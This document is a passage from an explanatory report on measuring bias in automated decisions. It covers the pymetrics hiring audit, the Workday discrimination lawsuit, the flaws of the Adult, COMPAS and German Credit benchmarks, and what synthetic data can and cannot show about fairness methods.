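| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | B's rate / A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 250 of 500 (50%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 1.20 |
| Finance job | 325 of 500 (65%) | 225 of 500 (45%) | **0.69** |
| Both together | 575 of 1,000 (57.5%) | 525 of 1,000 (52.5%) | **0.91** |

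Group B's advantage in the warehouse hides most of its disadvantage in finance. Group A's ratio for the warehouse job is 50/60, or 0.83, so only the finance job fails the rule. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) quotes an interview in which Bana gives a similar example and says it is roughly the pattern the researchers found.

Pooling results across jobs can hide a disadvantage even when it exists in every job. Suppose a model recommends 80% of group A and 60% of group B for warehouse work, and 40% of group A and 30% of group B for finance. Group B's recommendation rate is 0.75 times group A's in both jobs. But if 80% of group B's applications are for the warehouse and 80% of group A's are for finance, the overall rates are 54% for group B and 48% for group A, so group B appears to be favoured.

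Bommasani and colleagues analyzed each position separately and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data, against Asian applicants in 5.3% of 883, and against white applicants in 0.5% of 877. Many of the affected positions were popular, so they received 25.9% of all applications from Black people and 14.7% of those from Asian people. If the models had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward.

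With hundreds of positions to test, even a fair tool would fail in a few by chance. The percentages are already corrected for this, so that no more than 5% of the failures are expected to be false alarms. Without the correction, the rates rise to 17.6% for Black applicants and 8.5% for Asian applicants. Even grouping positions by occupation hid nearly all of the failures. In business and finance, for instance, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.83, which counts as a pass, although 13.9% of the individual positions failed.

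About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the affected people and positions. The counts are probably too low, but the percentages could be too high or too low if people who state their race differ from those who don't.

The models had no access to names or CVs, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each one before use. In a study the company had paid for, outside researchers confirmed that seven models they inspected were trained with a constraint against adverse impact. As in Amsterdam, passing a test during development did not guarantee the same result with later applicants, probably because applicants for a particular job differ from the people in the development data.

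The study can't show whether the rejected applicants would have done the jobs well, because it has no measure of their performance. It also can't show whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well.

A shared vendor also makes it harder to escape a bad result by applying elsewhere. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, and pymetrics reused their results for other applications in that time. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, a higher share than independent decisions would have produced. In a simulation, people had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. But in an earlier experiment, where researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, repeated rejections were about as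 common as independent decisions would produce.

### The Workday lawsuit

Workday, a much larger vendor, says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued it in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for over 100 jobs through companies using its tools and got none, and that some rejections arrived within hours (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). His CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have indicated his race.

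The judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, but let the plaintiffs argue that its tools disproportionately harm protected groups. In May 2025, she gave preliminary approval for people over 40 to join a collective age claim. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that in June 2026 she also let claims under California law proceed. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claim.

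In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to bring their other claims as a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminates.

The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its tools on information about employers' existing workforces, much as pymetrics did. Workday denies this. It told Fortune (2025) that its tools compare an applicant's qualifications with the job's requirements and are "not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics". This may be true, but it doesn't rule out a disparity, just as leaving race out of the pymetrics models didn't rule one out.

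Workday says in its latest filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data it had to hand over do not include it. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people in the age collective. The lawsuit concerns three features, which two companies built using different training data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on. A single disparity figure for all three could hide as much as the pooled figure for pymetrics did.

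One of Workday's arguments relies on weak evidence about whether the features changed the rejection rate. The plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that hadn't, but people joined the case because employers kept turning them down. Measuring the features' effect would require the results of all applicants, by age and race, from both kinds of employer.

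Long runs of rejections are weak evidence for the same reason. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employors received over 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made over 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application had a 1 in 13 chance of an offer, about 4 in 10,000 people who applied 100 times would get none. A platform this large will have some applicants with a record like Mobley's whether or not its software is biased.

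### Comparing models with human decision-makers

These cases can't show how common biased models are. Journalists and lawyers tend to examine systems they already suspect, which makes the known cases look worse than average. But Amsterdam and pymetrics gave outsiders unusual access, and organisations willing to do that may take more care than most. It's unclear which effect is larger.

Few studies compare a model with the people it replaced, and the results are mixed. In Amsterdam, the first model was more biased than the caseworkers, but the reweighted model was fairer than them on past applications. Bommasani and colleagues cite two hiring studies suggesting that employers who follow an algorithm's recommendations find better applicants, or ones from less traditional backgrounds. They also cite a study of a large company where people discriminated more when they had algorithmic recommendations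 than when they decided alone.

The experiment with invented applications found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions, lower than the 10.6% at pymetrics. This difference doesn't show that the employers in the experiment were fairer, because the experiment compared similar applications to isolate the effect of a name, while pymetrics' real applicants may have differed in ways that mattered for the job. Some of the employers in the experiment probably also used algorithms.

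Final decisions can also differ from a model's recommendations. According to earlier research that Bommasani and colleagues cite, recruiters may shortlist 18% to 31% of the applicants an algorithm ranks in the bottom half when there are fewer applications. If recruiters make these exceptions more often for one group than another, they could narrow or widen the model's disparity.

A pilot like Amsterdam's could provide a much better comparison. The city could have randomly assigned half of the incoming applications to caseworkers and half to the model. Investigators could then have checked a random sample from each half, including unflagged applications, without knowing the result of the first check. This would have shown whether the bias that appeared that summer came from the model or would have appeared under the caseworkers too.

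## How well do the standard fairness datasets stand in for real decisions?

Few researchers have access to a city's welfare files or a vendor's hiring records, so most test their methods on public benchmarks, and three of these dominate. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) reviewed 558 fairness articles from 2014 to mid-2021 and documented 226 datasets. More than 100 appeared only once, while Adult appeared in 118 articles, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35.

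| | Adult | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48,842 respondents to a US census survey, 1994 | 7,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, 2013–14 | 1,000 borrowers at a bank in southern Germany, 1973–75 |
| Label | Income above $50,000 | New arrest within two years | Paid every instalment on time |
| Decision it stands in for | None in particular | Release before trial | Whether to lend |

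All three datasets began as real records and keep whatever bias those records had, but a researcher who downloads one can't ask the bank clerk or the arresting officer how an entry came about.

German Credit, Adult and COMPAS owe their popularity partly to timing. An influential early paper on discrimination in data used German Credit in 2008, and another used Adult in 2009. The COMPAS data came from a 2016 investigation in which the newsroom ProPublica alleged that the COMPAS risk score was biased against Black defendants. Later researchers used the same datasets so they could compare their results with earlier ones. As Fabris and colleagues point out, the three do have merits: they come from human processes, they list protected characteristics, and the groups in them have different base rates. A familiar dataset also reassures readers that nobody made up the data to suit the method. But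 a dataset can have all these merits and still not resemble any decision that an institution makes today.

### Adult and the $50,000 line

The US Census Bureau collected Adult's data with trained interviewers and a sample designed to represent the population. No police officer or loan clerk chose who would be in it, so it lacks the selection problems of arrest and welfare files. The prediction task is weaker, because hardly anyone needs to guess whether a person earns more than $50,000, and the choice of that threshold affects most of what researchers measure.

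In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the Adult data back to the original survey and rebuilt a slightly larger version that includes people's actual incomes. In 1994 the median income was $26,000. An income of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. A model that predicted that no woman earned more than $50,000 would therefore be right for about 89% of women. A standard logistic regression is 85% accurate overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women.

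The model is most accurate for the disadvantaged groups because many of their members have lower incomes and are easy to classify. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how well it identifies high earners. When Ding and colleagues trained a stronger model on the rebuilt data, it found 58% of the white high earners but only 46.5% of the Black ones.

They then moved the income threshold from $6,000 to about $70,000 and retrained the model each time. Accuracy, the demographic parity difference and the equal opportunity gap all changed substantially. Removing the gaps also reduced accuracy much more with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000.

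An invented town with equal numbers of men and women suggests why. Suppose 65% of the men and 35% of the women earn over $25,000, and 26% of the men and 10% of the women earn over $50,000. A perfect model has a demographic parity difference of 30 points at the lower threshold and 16 points at the higher one. To equalise the rates, it must give wrong answers for at least 15% of the town at $25,000 but only 8% at $50,000, so a method tested at $50,000 will seem to lose less accuracy. The disparity is smaller at the higher threshold when measured as a difference but larger when measured as a ratio, because women pass at 54% of men's rate at $25,000 and at 38% of it at $50,000.

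Very high thresholds also make the estimated equal opportunity gap too uncertain for a useful comparison of methods, because few people pass them.

### What newer census data changes

As a replacement, Ding and colleagues released *folktables*, a software package that builds prediction tasks from a much larger census survey. The tasks cover income, employment, public health insurance, moving house and commuting time, for every US state and every year from 2014 to 2018. The national income task for 2018 has over 1.6 million records.

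Results varied widely between states. One common correction sets a separate score threshold for each group. When it enforced demographic parity on the income task, accuracy fell by less than 1 point in some states and by nearly 5 in others. A method that rewrites the inputs to hide the group reduced the demographic parity difference by 10 points in some states and hardly at all in others. A model that met the parity condition in the state where it was trained often failed it elsewhere. Results varied less over time. Models trained on 2014 data lost some accuracy by 2018, but their demographic parity difference stayed almost constant.

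Results also depend on whether researchers correct a single national model or a separate model for each state. Both approaches nearly eliminated the national gap between Black and white people, but the state models were 80.2% accurate and the national model was 79.2% accurate. Researchers who report one number for a method on "US income data" have made this choice, often without mentioning it.

The extra records did not shrink the racial gap. A model trained on the 2018 data correctly identified 66.5% of white high earners and 51.7% of Black ones, a gap of 14.8 points, compared with 11.5 points on the rebuilt 1994 data. The comparison is rough because earning more than $50,000 was more common by 2018, when about 63% of the people in the data earned less than that. But the 2018 data has too many records for chance to explain a gap of nearly 15 points.

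Folktables solves the problems of age, size and the fixed threshold, but its records don't include decisions. They describe what people earn and where they work, and nobody was accepted or refused based on the outcome the model predicts.

### COMPAS: a mistake that left the famous result standing

The COMPAS dataset is closer to a real decision. ProPublica combined risk scores from Broward County with court, jail and prison records to see who was arrested again within two years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an error in how ProPublica built the two-year file. The records ended around 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica correctly dropped such people if they had no new arrest, but mistakenly kept the 998 who had one.

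| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Rearrested within two years | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Medium or high score, among people not rearrested (false positive rate) | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Low score, among people rearrested (false negative rate) | 37.4% | 37.3% |
| Not rearrested, among people with a medium or high score | 39% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among people with a low score | 31% | 24% |

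The extra 998 people were all rearrested, so they don't affect the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people with no new arrest. The false negative rate could have changed, but it barely did because the extra people had almost the same mix of scores as the others who were rearrested. The measures in the last two rows are calculated from people with and without a new arrest, so they depend on how many of each are in the file.

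ProPublica's best-known finding therefore still holds. In both versions of the file, among people who were not rearrested, 44.8% of Black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made the score, based its defence on figures like those in the last two rows, and it also missed the error.

The error is more serious for someone training a new model, because the model learns to overestimate risk and a test set from the same file has the same error, so testing doesn't reveal it.

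### Why correcting the file would not be enough

Bao, Zhou and colleagues, in *It's COMPASlicated*, argue that data of this kind would make poor benchmarks even without processing errors. The label records arrests rather than offenses, and in COMPAS it includes arrests made after the original case had closed, when pretrial release was no longer being decided.

The inputs have similar problems. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, who had worked as a public defender in New Orleans. In her experience, three past arrests were weak evidence against a Black man, because police arrested Black men for trivial things all the time, but the same record suggested that a white man was "really bad news". The race labels are also unreliable. In a study that Bao and colleagues cite, officers recorded race inconsistently for everyone except the people they recorded as Black.

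Judges in most places can overrule a risk tool's score, and many do. Places also differ in what they call high risk. In one study, the predicted chance of rearrest for "high-risk" people ranged from 10% to 42% across tools. A method that equalises error rates in the COMPAS file may therefore not change who is jailed before trial. According to Fabris and colleagues, the file doesn't clearly show who was detained before trial, so researchers can't easily check.

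These objections are decisive against using COMPAS to support claims about courts. They are weaker when the aim is only to test whether a new algorithm behaves as its equations predict, which is how many researchers justify still using the dataset. Zehlike, Loosley and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Incompatibility*, accept that recorded outcomes in criminal justice may be skewed against some groups, but still use COMPAS as one of three tests of their method. However, a table of COMPAS results looks like evidence about criminal justice to anyone who doesn't read the caveats.

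### German Credit and the column that isn't sex

The German Credit dataset contains real lending outcomes, but only for people whose loans the bank approved. The curators also included a far higher share of bad loans than the bank usually had, so the file's 300 bad loans out of 1,000 can't be used to estimate how often borrowers defaulted.

The German Credit dataset's documentation was also wrong. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected release, describes "severe errors in the coding information" of the original. Many researchers used a column that combines sex with marital status to separate men from women. But as Fabris and colleagues explain, single men share a code with women who are or have been married, so nobody can recover the borrowers' sex from that column. Papers continued to report gaps between "men" and "women" in this dataset for years after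 the correction. Those gaps compare groups whose mix of men and women is unknown, so the true gap could be larger, smaller or reversed.

The original documentation also reversed the codes for foreign workers, so that fewer than 5% of the borrowers at a German bank appeared to be German. This error doesn't affect a model's accuracy, but it does affect how people interpret the model. If a researcher relying on those codes had reported that a model penalised foreign workers, the model would actually have favoured them.

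When groups are defined by age, as in the label-flipping experiments described earlier, the coding of sex doesn't matter, but the file's small size is still a problem. Suppose a team tests a model on 300 records, including 210 good loans, 40 of them to young borrowers. If the model correctly identifies about 80% of good loans in both age groups, the margin of error on the equal opportunity gap is about 14 points, so a method could appear to create or remove a 10-point gap by chance.

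### Do the rankings hold on other datasets?

Practitioners would like to know whether a correction that performs best on Adult and COMPAS will also perform best on other datasets. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) assembled FairGround, a collection of 44 datasets ranging from 118 records to 3.2 million. They paired each dataset with one or more protected characteristics, such as race, sex or a combination of the two, which gave 136 scenarios. On each scenario they tried seven methods for reducing bias and an ordinary logistic regression, repeating each with five random splits of the data, for a total of 5,440 models.

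No method was consistently best. Three tended to rank well, but their positions varied considerably across scenarios. One of these, which rewrites inputs to hide group membership, sometimes failed to produce a usable model. Another often improved fairness but sharply reduced accuracy. In a large share of cases, the methods had practically no effect, changing a measure by no more than 0.01.

Simson and colleagues also trained models to predict, from a dataset's characteristics, how well each method would work. Proxy strength was an influential predictor of the change in error-rate gaps across all the methods. This fits the earlier finding that biased labels do more harm when the other inputs reveal a person's group. Differences in base rates mattered a lot for some methods and very little for others. A team could measure both properties in its own data before choosing a method. However, these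 are associations, and nobody has shown that changing a dataset's proxy strength would change the ranking as predicted.

The experiment reduced every characteristic to two groups and used default settings, so careful tuning might have made some methods more reliable. The collection also doesn't represent decisions worldwide, since nearly 60% of its datasets come from the United States. The instability is still a good reason to distrust a ranking based on three datasets.

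### When the measurement decides the result

Fairness results can depend heavily on the details of the test. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, September 2026) applied one correction, separate score thresholds for each group, to achieve demographic parity in eight evaluations that ranged from bar exams to farm loans. Two of the eight use the same law school data, so there are seven independent sources. The correction narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it was initially above 20 points, and widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it was initially below 5 points.

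These results suggest correcting large gaps and leaving small ones alone, though the evidence for leaving small ones alone is much weaker. The three small gaps widened by only 0.1, 1.1 and 2.2 points, and the two larger increases come from farm loans, where the groups were types of business rather than people with a protected characteristic.

The five failures among the large gaps are mostly artifacts of very small groups. Narla measured the gap between the highest and lowest groups, however small they were, and the COMPAS test set contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American. With one person in a group, the rate of positive predictions can only be 0% or 100%.

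| Demographic parity difference | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression, all groups | 0.545 | 0.714 |
| Same model, groups of at least 30 | 0.385 | 0.187 |
| Student grades, random forest, thresholds set on training data | 0.235 | 0.363 |
| Same method, thresholds set on held-out data | 0.235 | 0.007 |

Leaving out eight of the 1,235 people in the COMPAS test set changes the correction's measured effect from harmful to helpful. When groups this small are excluded, the correction narrows 13 of the 14 large gaps. Excluding them gives a better estimate of the method's effect, but it also leaves out the smallest minorities, and an auditor who cares about them needs more data on them.

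The student-grades result has a different cause. A random forest can fit its training records almost perfectly, so its scores on those records are much closer to 0 or 1 than its scores on new people. Thresholds chosen from the training scores are therefore wrong for new people.

Parity can also come with an unwanted rise in predicted defaults across all groups. On data from Lending Club, an American loan platform, one model initially predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. After the correction, the ratio was close to 1, but the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, up from under 4%. Only 20% of borrowers in the data defaulted. Part of the rise came from a switch to a different goal for setting the thresholds, which Narla didn't test separately from the fairness condition.

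### Gaps that chance can create

A benchmark can also make models look more unfair than they are. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 logistic regressions on random resamples of the COMPAS training data and compared their predictions for the same people. For one defendant, all 100 models predicted a new offence. For another, half did and half didn't, so that person's result depended on which model a researcher trained.

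They measure this with *self-consistency*, the probability that two models from the same process agree about a person:

self-consistency = 1 − 2 × B₀ × B₁ / (B × (B − 1))

where B is the number of models, B₀ the number that predict "no" and B₁ the number that predict "yes". If 80 of 100 models agree, the value is about 0.68, and an even split gives about 0.5. With random forests on COMPAS, about half of the people in the test set were below 0.7 and nearly a quarter were close to 0.5.

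The same variation affects gaps between groups. Suppose a training process is fair on average, but the gap in any single run varies around zero with a standard deviation of 5 points. A typical run will then show a gap of about 4 points in one direction or the other. Researchers who train one model, report its gap and then try to fix it may be correcting noise.

Cooper and colleagues took a majority vote over 101 models and made a prediction only when self-consistency was at least 0.75, which meant that at least 87 models had to agree. On COMPAS, the gap in false positive rates between white and non-white defendants was between 1.8 and 3 percentage points, even though they used no method designed to improve fairness. They found gaps close to zero on nearly every benchmark they tried, including mortgage data with hundreds of thousands of records, though Adult was one of two exceptions.

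They conclude that much of the unfairness reported on these benchmarks comes from variation between models. Their argument about single runs is sound, but their figures may understate the gaps that remain. For random forests on Adult, they report false negative rates of 5.3% for women and 11.6% for men, which would mean the models correctly identified around nine in ten high earners. The strong model that Ding and colleagues trained on nearly the same data identified little more than half.

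The figures make more sense as shares of all women and all men. About 11% of the women and 30% of the men in Adult are high earners. Dividing by these shares gives miss rates of roughly 48% for women and 39% for men, so the models would miss a larger share of the high-earning women. This gap of about 9 points is close to the 8-point gap on Adult in the label-flipping experiments before any labels were flipped. If the COMPAS figures were calculated in the same way, their average gap of 2 points would correspond to about 7 or 8. This is an inference from the published numbers, but it would explain why the gaps look so much smaller than other researchers' results.

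Declining to predict also changes who is in the comparison. With random forests, almost half of the COMPAS test set would get no prediction at the 0.75 level. On Adult, the models were wrong about nearly 40% of the people they declined to classify, compared with 8% of the rest. A court or a lender would still have to decide about the people without predictions, and the benchmark doesn't measure how fair those decisions would be.

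Nor does averaging help with biased labels, because every resample contains the same errors.

### Understated, overstated or misplaced

Benchmarks are most likely to understate a problem when whatever caused it also affected the test labels or kept people out of the dataset. A model trained on German Credit could wrongly refuse the kinds of applicants whom the bank refused in 1974, and its test score wouldn't fall, because none of those applicants are in the test set. Detecting this error requires information from outside the dataset, however many times the model is trained.

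Overstatement is easier to detect. It usually comes from a small group, a single training run or a search for the largest gap among many groups. Repeating the experiment on many splits of the data and reporting the size of each group will expose most of it.

Sometimes the gap in a dataset is real but has little bearing on the decision a reader has in mind. Adult's gap between men and women mostly reflects American pay in 1994. A lender that finds a way to close that gap has learned nothing about whether its own staff record late payments more strictly for women. Similarly, a COMPAS result is little evidence of how judges decide.

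Benchmarks are still useful for ruling out methods. A correction that has no effect on dozens of varied datasets probably won't fix a welfare office's model, and running that check is easy. Success on benchmarks is a much less reliable guide to how a method will perform in real use. Even Amsterdam's test on its own past applications failed to predict which groups its model would disadvantage in the live pilot.

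## What can synthetic data show, and what does it leave out?

A bank that corrects for biased records can't use the same records to check whether the correction worked, because they contain only the recorded outcomes, which may be wrong. With synthetic data, the maker generates the true outcomes first and then distorts them to produce the records. A researcher can train a model on the distorted records, apply a correction, and compare the results with the true outcomes, which the model never saw. Real data allow this only when someone can measure the true outcomes separately, as with blood tests for diabetes. Flipping labels in a real dataset like Adult only partly substitutes for this, because it leaves the existing errors in place.

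### A generator with a switch for each bias

Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues wrote a program that generates invented records with chosen kinds of bias, which they describe in *Bias on Demand* (2023). Each person has a group A, which is 0 or 1, resources R, such as a salary, and a further characteristic Q, such as one of four zones in a city. Together these determine a hidden score:

S = a × R − b × Q − h × A + noise

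Here a and b set how much salary and zone matter, and h lowers the score of everyone in group 1. The true outcome is positive, meaning for instance that the person is creditworthy, if S is above a cutoff. The program then generates what the bank's staff record:

recorded S = S − m × A + noise

The recorded outcome is positive if the recorded score is above the same cutoff, so setting m above zero creates label bias against group 1. Similar equations can distort salary and zone, and the program can also remove people or columns.

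| Kind of bias | What the program changes | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Worsens one group's real salary, zone or score | Employers pay women less |
| Measurement bias | Lowers one group's recorded salary or score, but not the real one | Clerks are stricter about women's late payments |
| Representation bias | Leaves out part of one group, keeping those with low salaries | The file includes mainly poorly paid women |
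| Omitted variable | Removes salary from the inputs | The bank never asked about income |

With every switch off, a random forest was right 86% of the time and found 82% of the positive cases in each group, according to the supplement to the paper, which Baumann (2025) reprints in the thesis *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*. So if a gap between the groups appears when a researcher turns on a switch, it must come from that switch or from chance.

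### One setting worked by hand

Suppose five men and five women apply for loans, and each woman has the same salary and zone as one of the men. Let a and b be 1, h be 0 and m be 3, with no noise. Women's recorded scores are then 3 points too low. The program sets the cutoff at the average recorded score, which is 2.9 for these ten people.

| Salary | Zone | True score | Creditworthy? | Man's record | Woman's recorded score | Woman's record |
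|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | No | Bad | −3 | Bad |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | Yes | Good | 0 | **Bad** |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | Yes | Good | 1 | **Bad** |
| 8 | 1 | 7 | Yes | Good | 4 | Good |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | Yes | Good | 5 | Good |

Four of the five women are creditworthy, but only two have a good record. A model given the sex column that fits this file perfectly would approve four men and two women. Its equal opportunity gap is zero when measured against the records in the file. But it approves all the creditworthy men and only half of the creditworthy women, so the gap in true creditworthiness terms is 50 points.

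Equalising the approval rates fixes this. Subtracting 3 from every woman's score doesn't change the women's order, so a lower cutoff for women adds exactly the two whose records are wrong. Deleting the sex column also closes the gap, because sex can't be inferred from salary and zone here. Half of the people with a salary of 4 or 6 have a good record, so the bank approves or refuses them depending on its threshold, whether they are men or women. In the full experiments, with 100,000 records for each setting, Baumann and colleagues found that both remedies worked against label bias of this kind. Methods that equalise error rates failed because they calculated the errors from the distorted labels.

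If m is instead 0 and h is 3, the women's true scores are 3 points lower, perhaps because of past discrimination. The bank sees the same file, but now all three women with bad records really are poor risks, and equalising approval rates would mean lending to two of them. With the program's noise switched on, the two files would differ slightly, but a bank still couldn't tell which situation it was in. *ProbLog4Fairness*, which uses a simplified version of the generator, combines the two settings into one because they are mathematically equivalent.

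A generator can therefore show which remedy works under a given assumption about how the bias arose. Checking whether that assumption holds for a particular bank requires evidence about its clerks and customers, which synthetic data cannot provide.

### What the equations leave out

How well both remedies work depends on how simple the invented bias is. Lowering women's cutoff works when every woman loses the same number of points. In another experiment, described in the supplement, the invented clerks were stricter with low-paid women and more lenient with well-paid ones. With a shift of 3 points, a low-paid woman with a true score of 5 gets a recorded score of 2, while a well-paid woman with a true score of 3 gets a 6. No single cutoff for women can restore their correct order. Baumann reports that equalising approval rates then had little effect on the other gaps, although deleting the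 sex column still worked.

Deleting the group column works in these lending experiments because the other inputs have a proxy strength of 0.5, compared with 0.93 in Adult. Baumann and colleagues also tested deletion in a university admissions example. It changed nothing when they lowered one group's real test scores, but it created a gap when they lowered only the recorded scores, because the model could no longer correct the error. Testing deletion only on the lending example would therefore make it look much safer than it is.

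The effect of missing data also depends on which people are missing. Removing members of one group at random had no effect on the gaps until hardly any were left, but keeping mainly those with low salaries led to large gaps in approval rates and in the share of positive cases found. This helps to explain why removing 80% of the women from the Adult dataset at random did so little, and it suggests that experiments with random removal may understate what happens when a police force or a bank selects people unevenly.

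Most of the experiments introduce one bias at a time. When Baumann and colleagues combined historical and measurement bias, the effects added up, but both biases had the same strength and disadvantaged the same group. A real police file might combine selective stops, uneven detection and missing race entries with a change in patrol policy halfway through. The generator's equations include neither missing values nor dates. A programmer could add them, but would have to specify how they interact, and those interactions are usually unknown in the real file. Baumann and colleagues say that they chose simple, mostly linear relationships and that many other versions are possible.

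Someone also has to choose how strong the bias is. In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) used the generator alongside Adult, COMPAS and newer census data to compare methods for reducing bias. They adjusted the generator's settings until the fairness measures showed large gaps. This is a reasonable way to test whether a method can work at all, but it provides little evidence of how well the method handles moderate gaps. The synthetic data also gave their models only two inputs, whereas a real dataset may contain hundreds of weak clues to a person's group.

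These choices matter more as other researchers adopt the generator. *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) uses nearly the same equations for loan decisions. If several papers find that a method works on such data, their findings are only partly independent, because they rely on the same simplifications.

### Planted shortcuts and real photographs

Researchers can make synthetic data more realistic by planting a known bias in real data. *fAux* (2022) does this by merging two real datasets, one with patterns that indicate the outcome and one with patterns that indicate the group. Researchers control how often the two kinds of pattern appear together. For example, they could attach pictures of clothes to pictures of handwritten digits so that 90% of the sevens come with a shirt. A model may then learn the shirt as a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in this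 dataset but wouldn't elsewhere. The merged data keep the noise and irregular patterns of real data, and the researchers still know what the shortcut is.

Ordinary photographs contain several shortcuts that nobody added deliberately. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025) examined four photo collections that researchers use to test image models for gender bias. They took equal numbers of pictures of men and women from each collection and trained models to guess the person's gender from one kind of information alone. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

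| Information | Accuracy across the four collections |
|---|---|
| Objects in the picture | 71–81% |
| Background, with the person blacked out | 58–66% |
| Colours | 56–68% |
| Lighting | 50–60% |

A typical bias test asks a model whether the person in a photo could become a teacher, for example, and compares how often it answers "yes" for men and for women. A difference could come from the objects or the room instead of the person. Hirota and colleagues altered the photos slightly and repeated the tests. Hiding 10% of the objects changed the measured gap for one model, LLaVA-OneVision, by 20% on average. Lightly blurring the background changed it by 166% in one photo collection, and by up to 175% for another model. For CLIP models, which match pictures to text, the same blurring changed the bias score by up to 43%. Changes in lighting usually had little effect.

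The largest percentage changes look more dramatic than they are, because some of the original gaps were small. A gap that goes from 2 points in favour of men to 1.3 points in favour of women has changed by 165%. The changes in ranking are more worrying for anyone choosing between models. In one collection, hiding objects moved the model Qwen2-VL from least biased to second most biased.

The features that revealed gender best also tended to shift the scores most, but the correlation was only 0.31 for question-answering models and 0.54 for CLIP models, so much of the instability must have other causes, such as differences between models. Removing one planted shortcut is a much easier test of a method than these photographs would be, because a model that can no longer use the background may still use the objects.

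Generating controlled images should help in principle, because a researcher can depict the same office with a man and then with a woman. But Hirota and colleagues warn that image generators introduce their own biases, and they doubt that anyone can build a benchmark free of shortcuts. They recommend that researchers report both a bias score and how much it changes when they alter the photos.

Generated text can carry bias as well. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, found that a language model can pick up social biases from text written by another model, even if each passage looks neutral. They had made the source models biased on purpose, so the study doesn't show how often this happens.

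Some synthetic data are produced by a program that imitates a real dataset to protect people's privacy. Angelozzi and Arcolezi point out that these copies can reproduce or even amplify the original's biases. The copies also lack the main advantage of invented data, which is that its maker knows the true outcomes.

### Do synthetic and natural tests agree?

A few researchers have run the same kind of test on both synthetic and real data. In *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection*, Lamsaf, Cascone and colleagues (2025) studied five programs for telling computer-generated faces from real ones. They used two image generators to produce faces with every combination of 25 attributes, such as sex, age, hair colour and make-up. There were 46,656 combinations, and each generator made four images of each. Because the set covers every combination, it includes unrealistic faces, such as children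 with beards.

The share of generated faces that a program correctly identified differed by up to about 5 percentage points depending on a single attribute. The five programs had different biases on the same images, so flaws in the generated faces probably weren't the main cause.

Because the set was complete, Lamsaf and colleagues could compare faces that differed in only one of the listed attributes. They give nine cases in which this revealed a difference that comparing overall averages had missed. For one program, the p-value for heavy make-up fell from 0.72 to below 0.001. However, six of the nine cases would not meet the stricter threshold they set for their main results to account for 250 tests.

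They then tested the programs on CelebA, a collection of real photos of celebrities, and concluded that the biases in the synthetic data were generally present there too. The evidence for this is weak. They compare the two sets of results in a chart, without a correlation or other overall measure. The tests also involve opposite errors, since a program can be wrong about a generated face only by calling it real, and about a photo only by calling it fake. A program that tends to label blond people fake would do well on generated blond faces and badly on real ones.

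The evidence is stronger for text. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, tested language models by swapping names in sentences where the other words determine the correct label. If a sentence says that a country's funding claims collapsed when its partners asked for proof, a model should label the country "not credible" whether it is Sweden or Algeria. A name's bias score is how much more or less favourable the model's labels are, on average, for that name than for other names in the same sentences.

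They calculated these scores once with sentences written by the language model GPT-5.1 and once with sentences from four existing datasets. The table shows the correlations in English for two versions of Llama-3-70B, one trained further to follow instructions.

| Source of the natural sentences | Names swapped | Base version | Instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Politicians | 0.93 | 0.94 |
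| News articles | Political parties | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Tweets | Politicians | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Financial texts | Companies | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Fact-checked statements | News sources | 0.88 | 0.74 |

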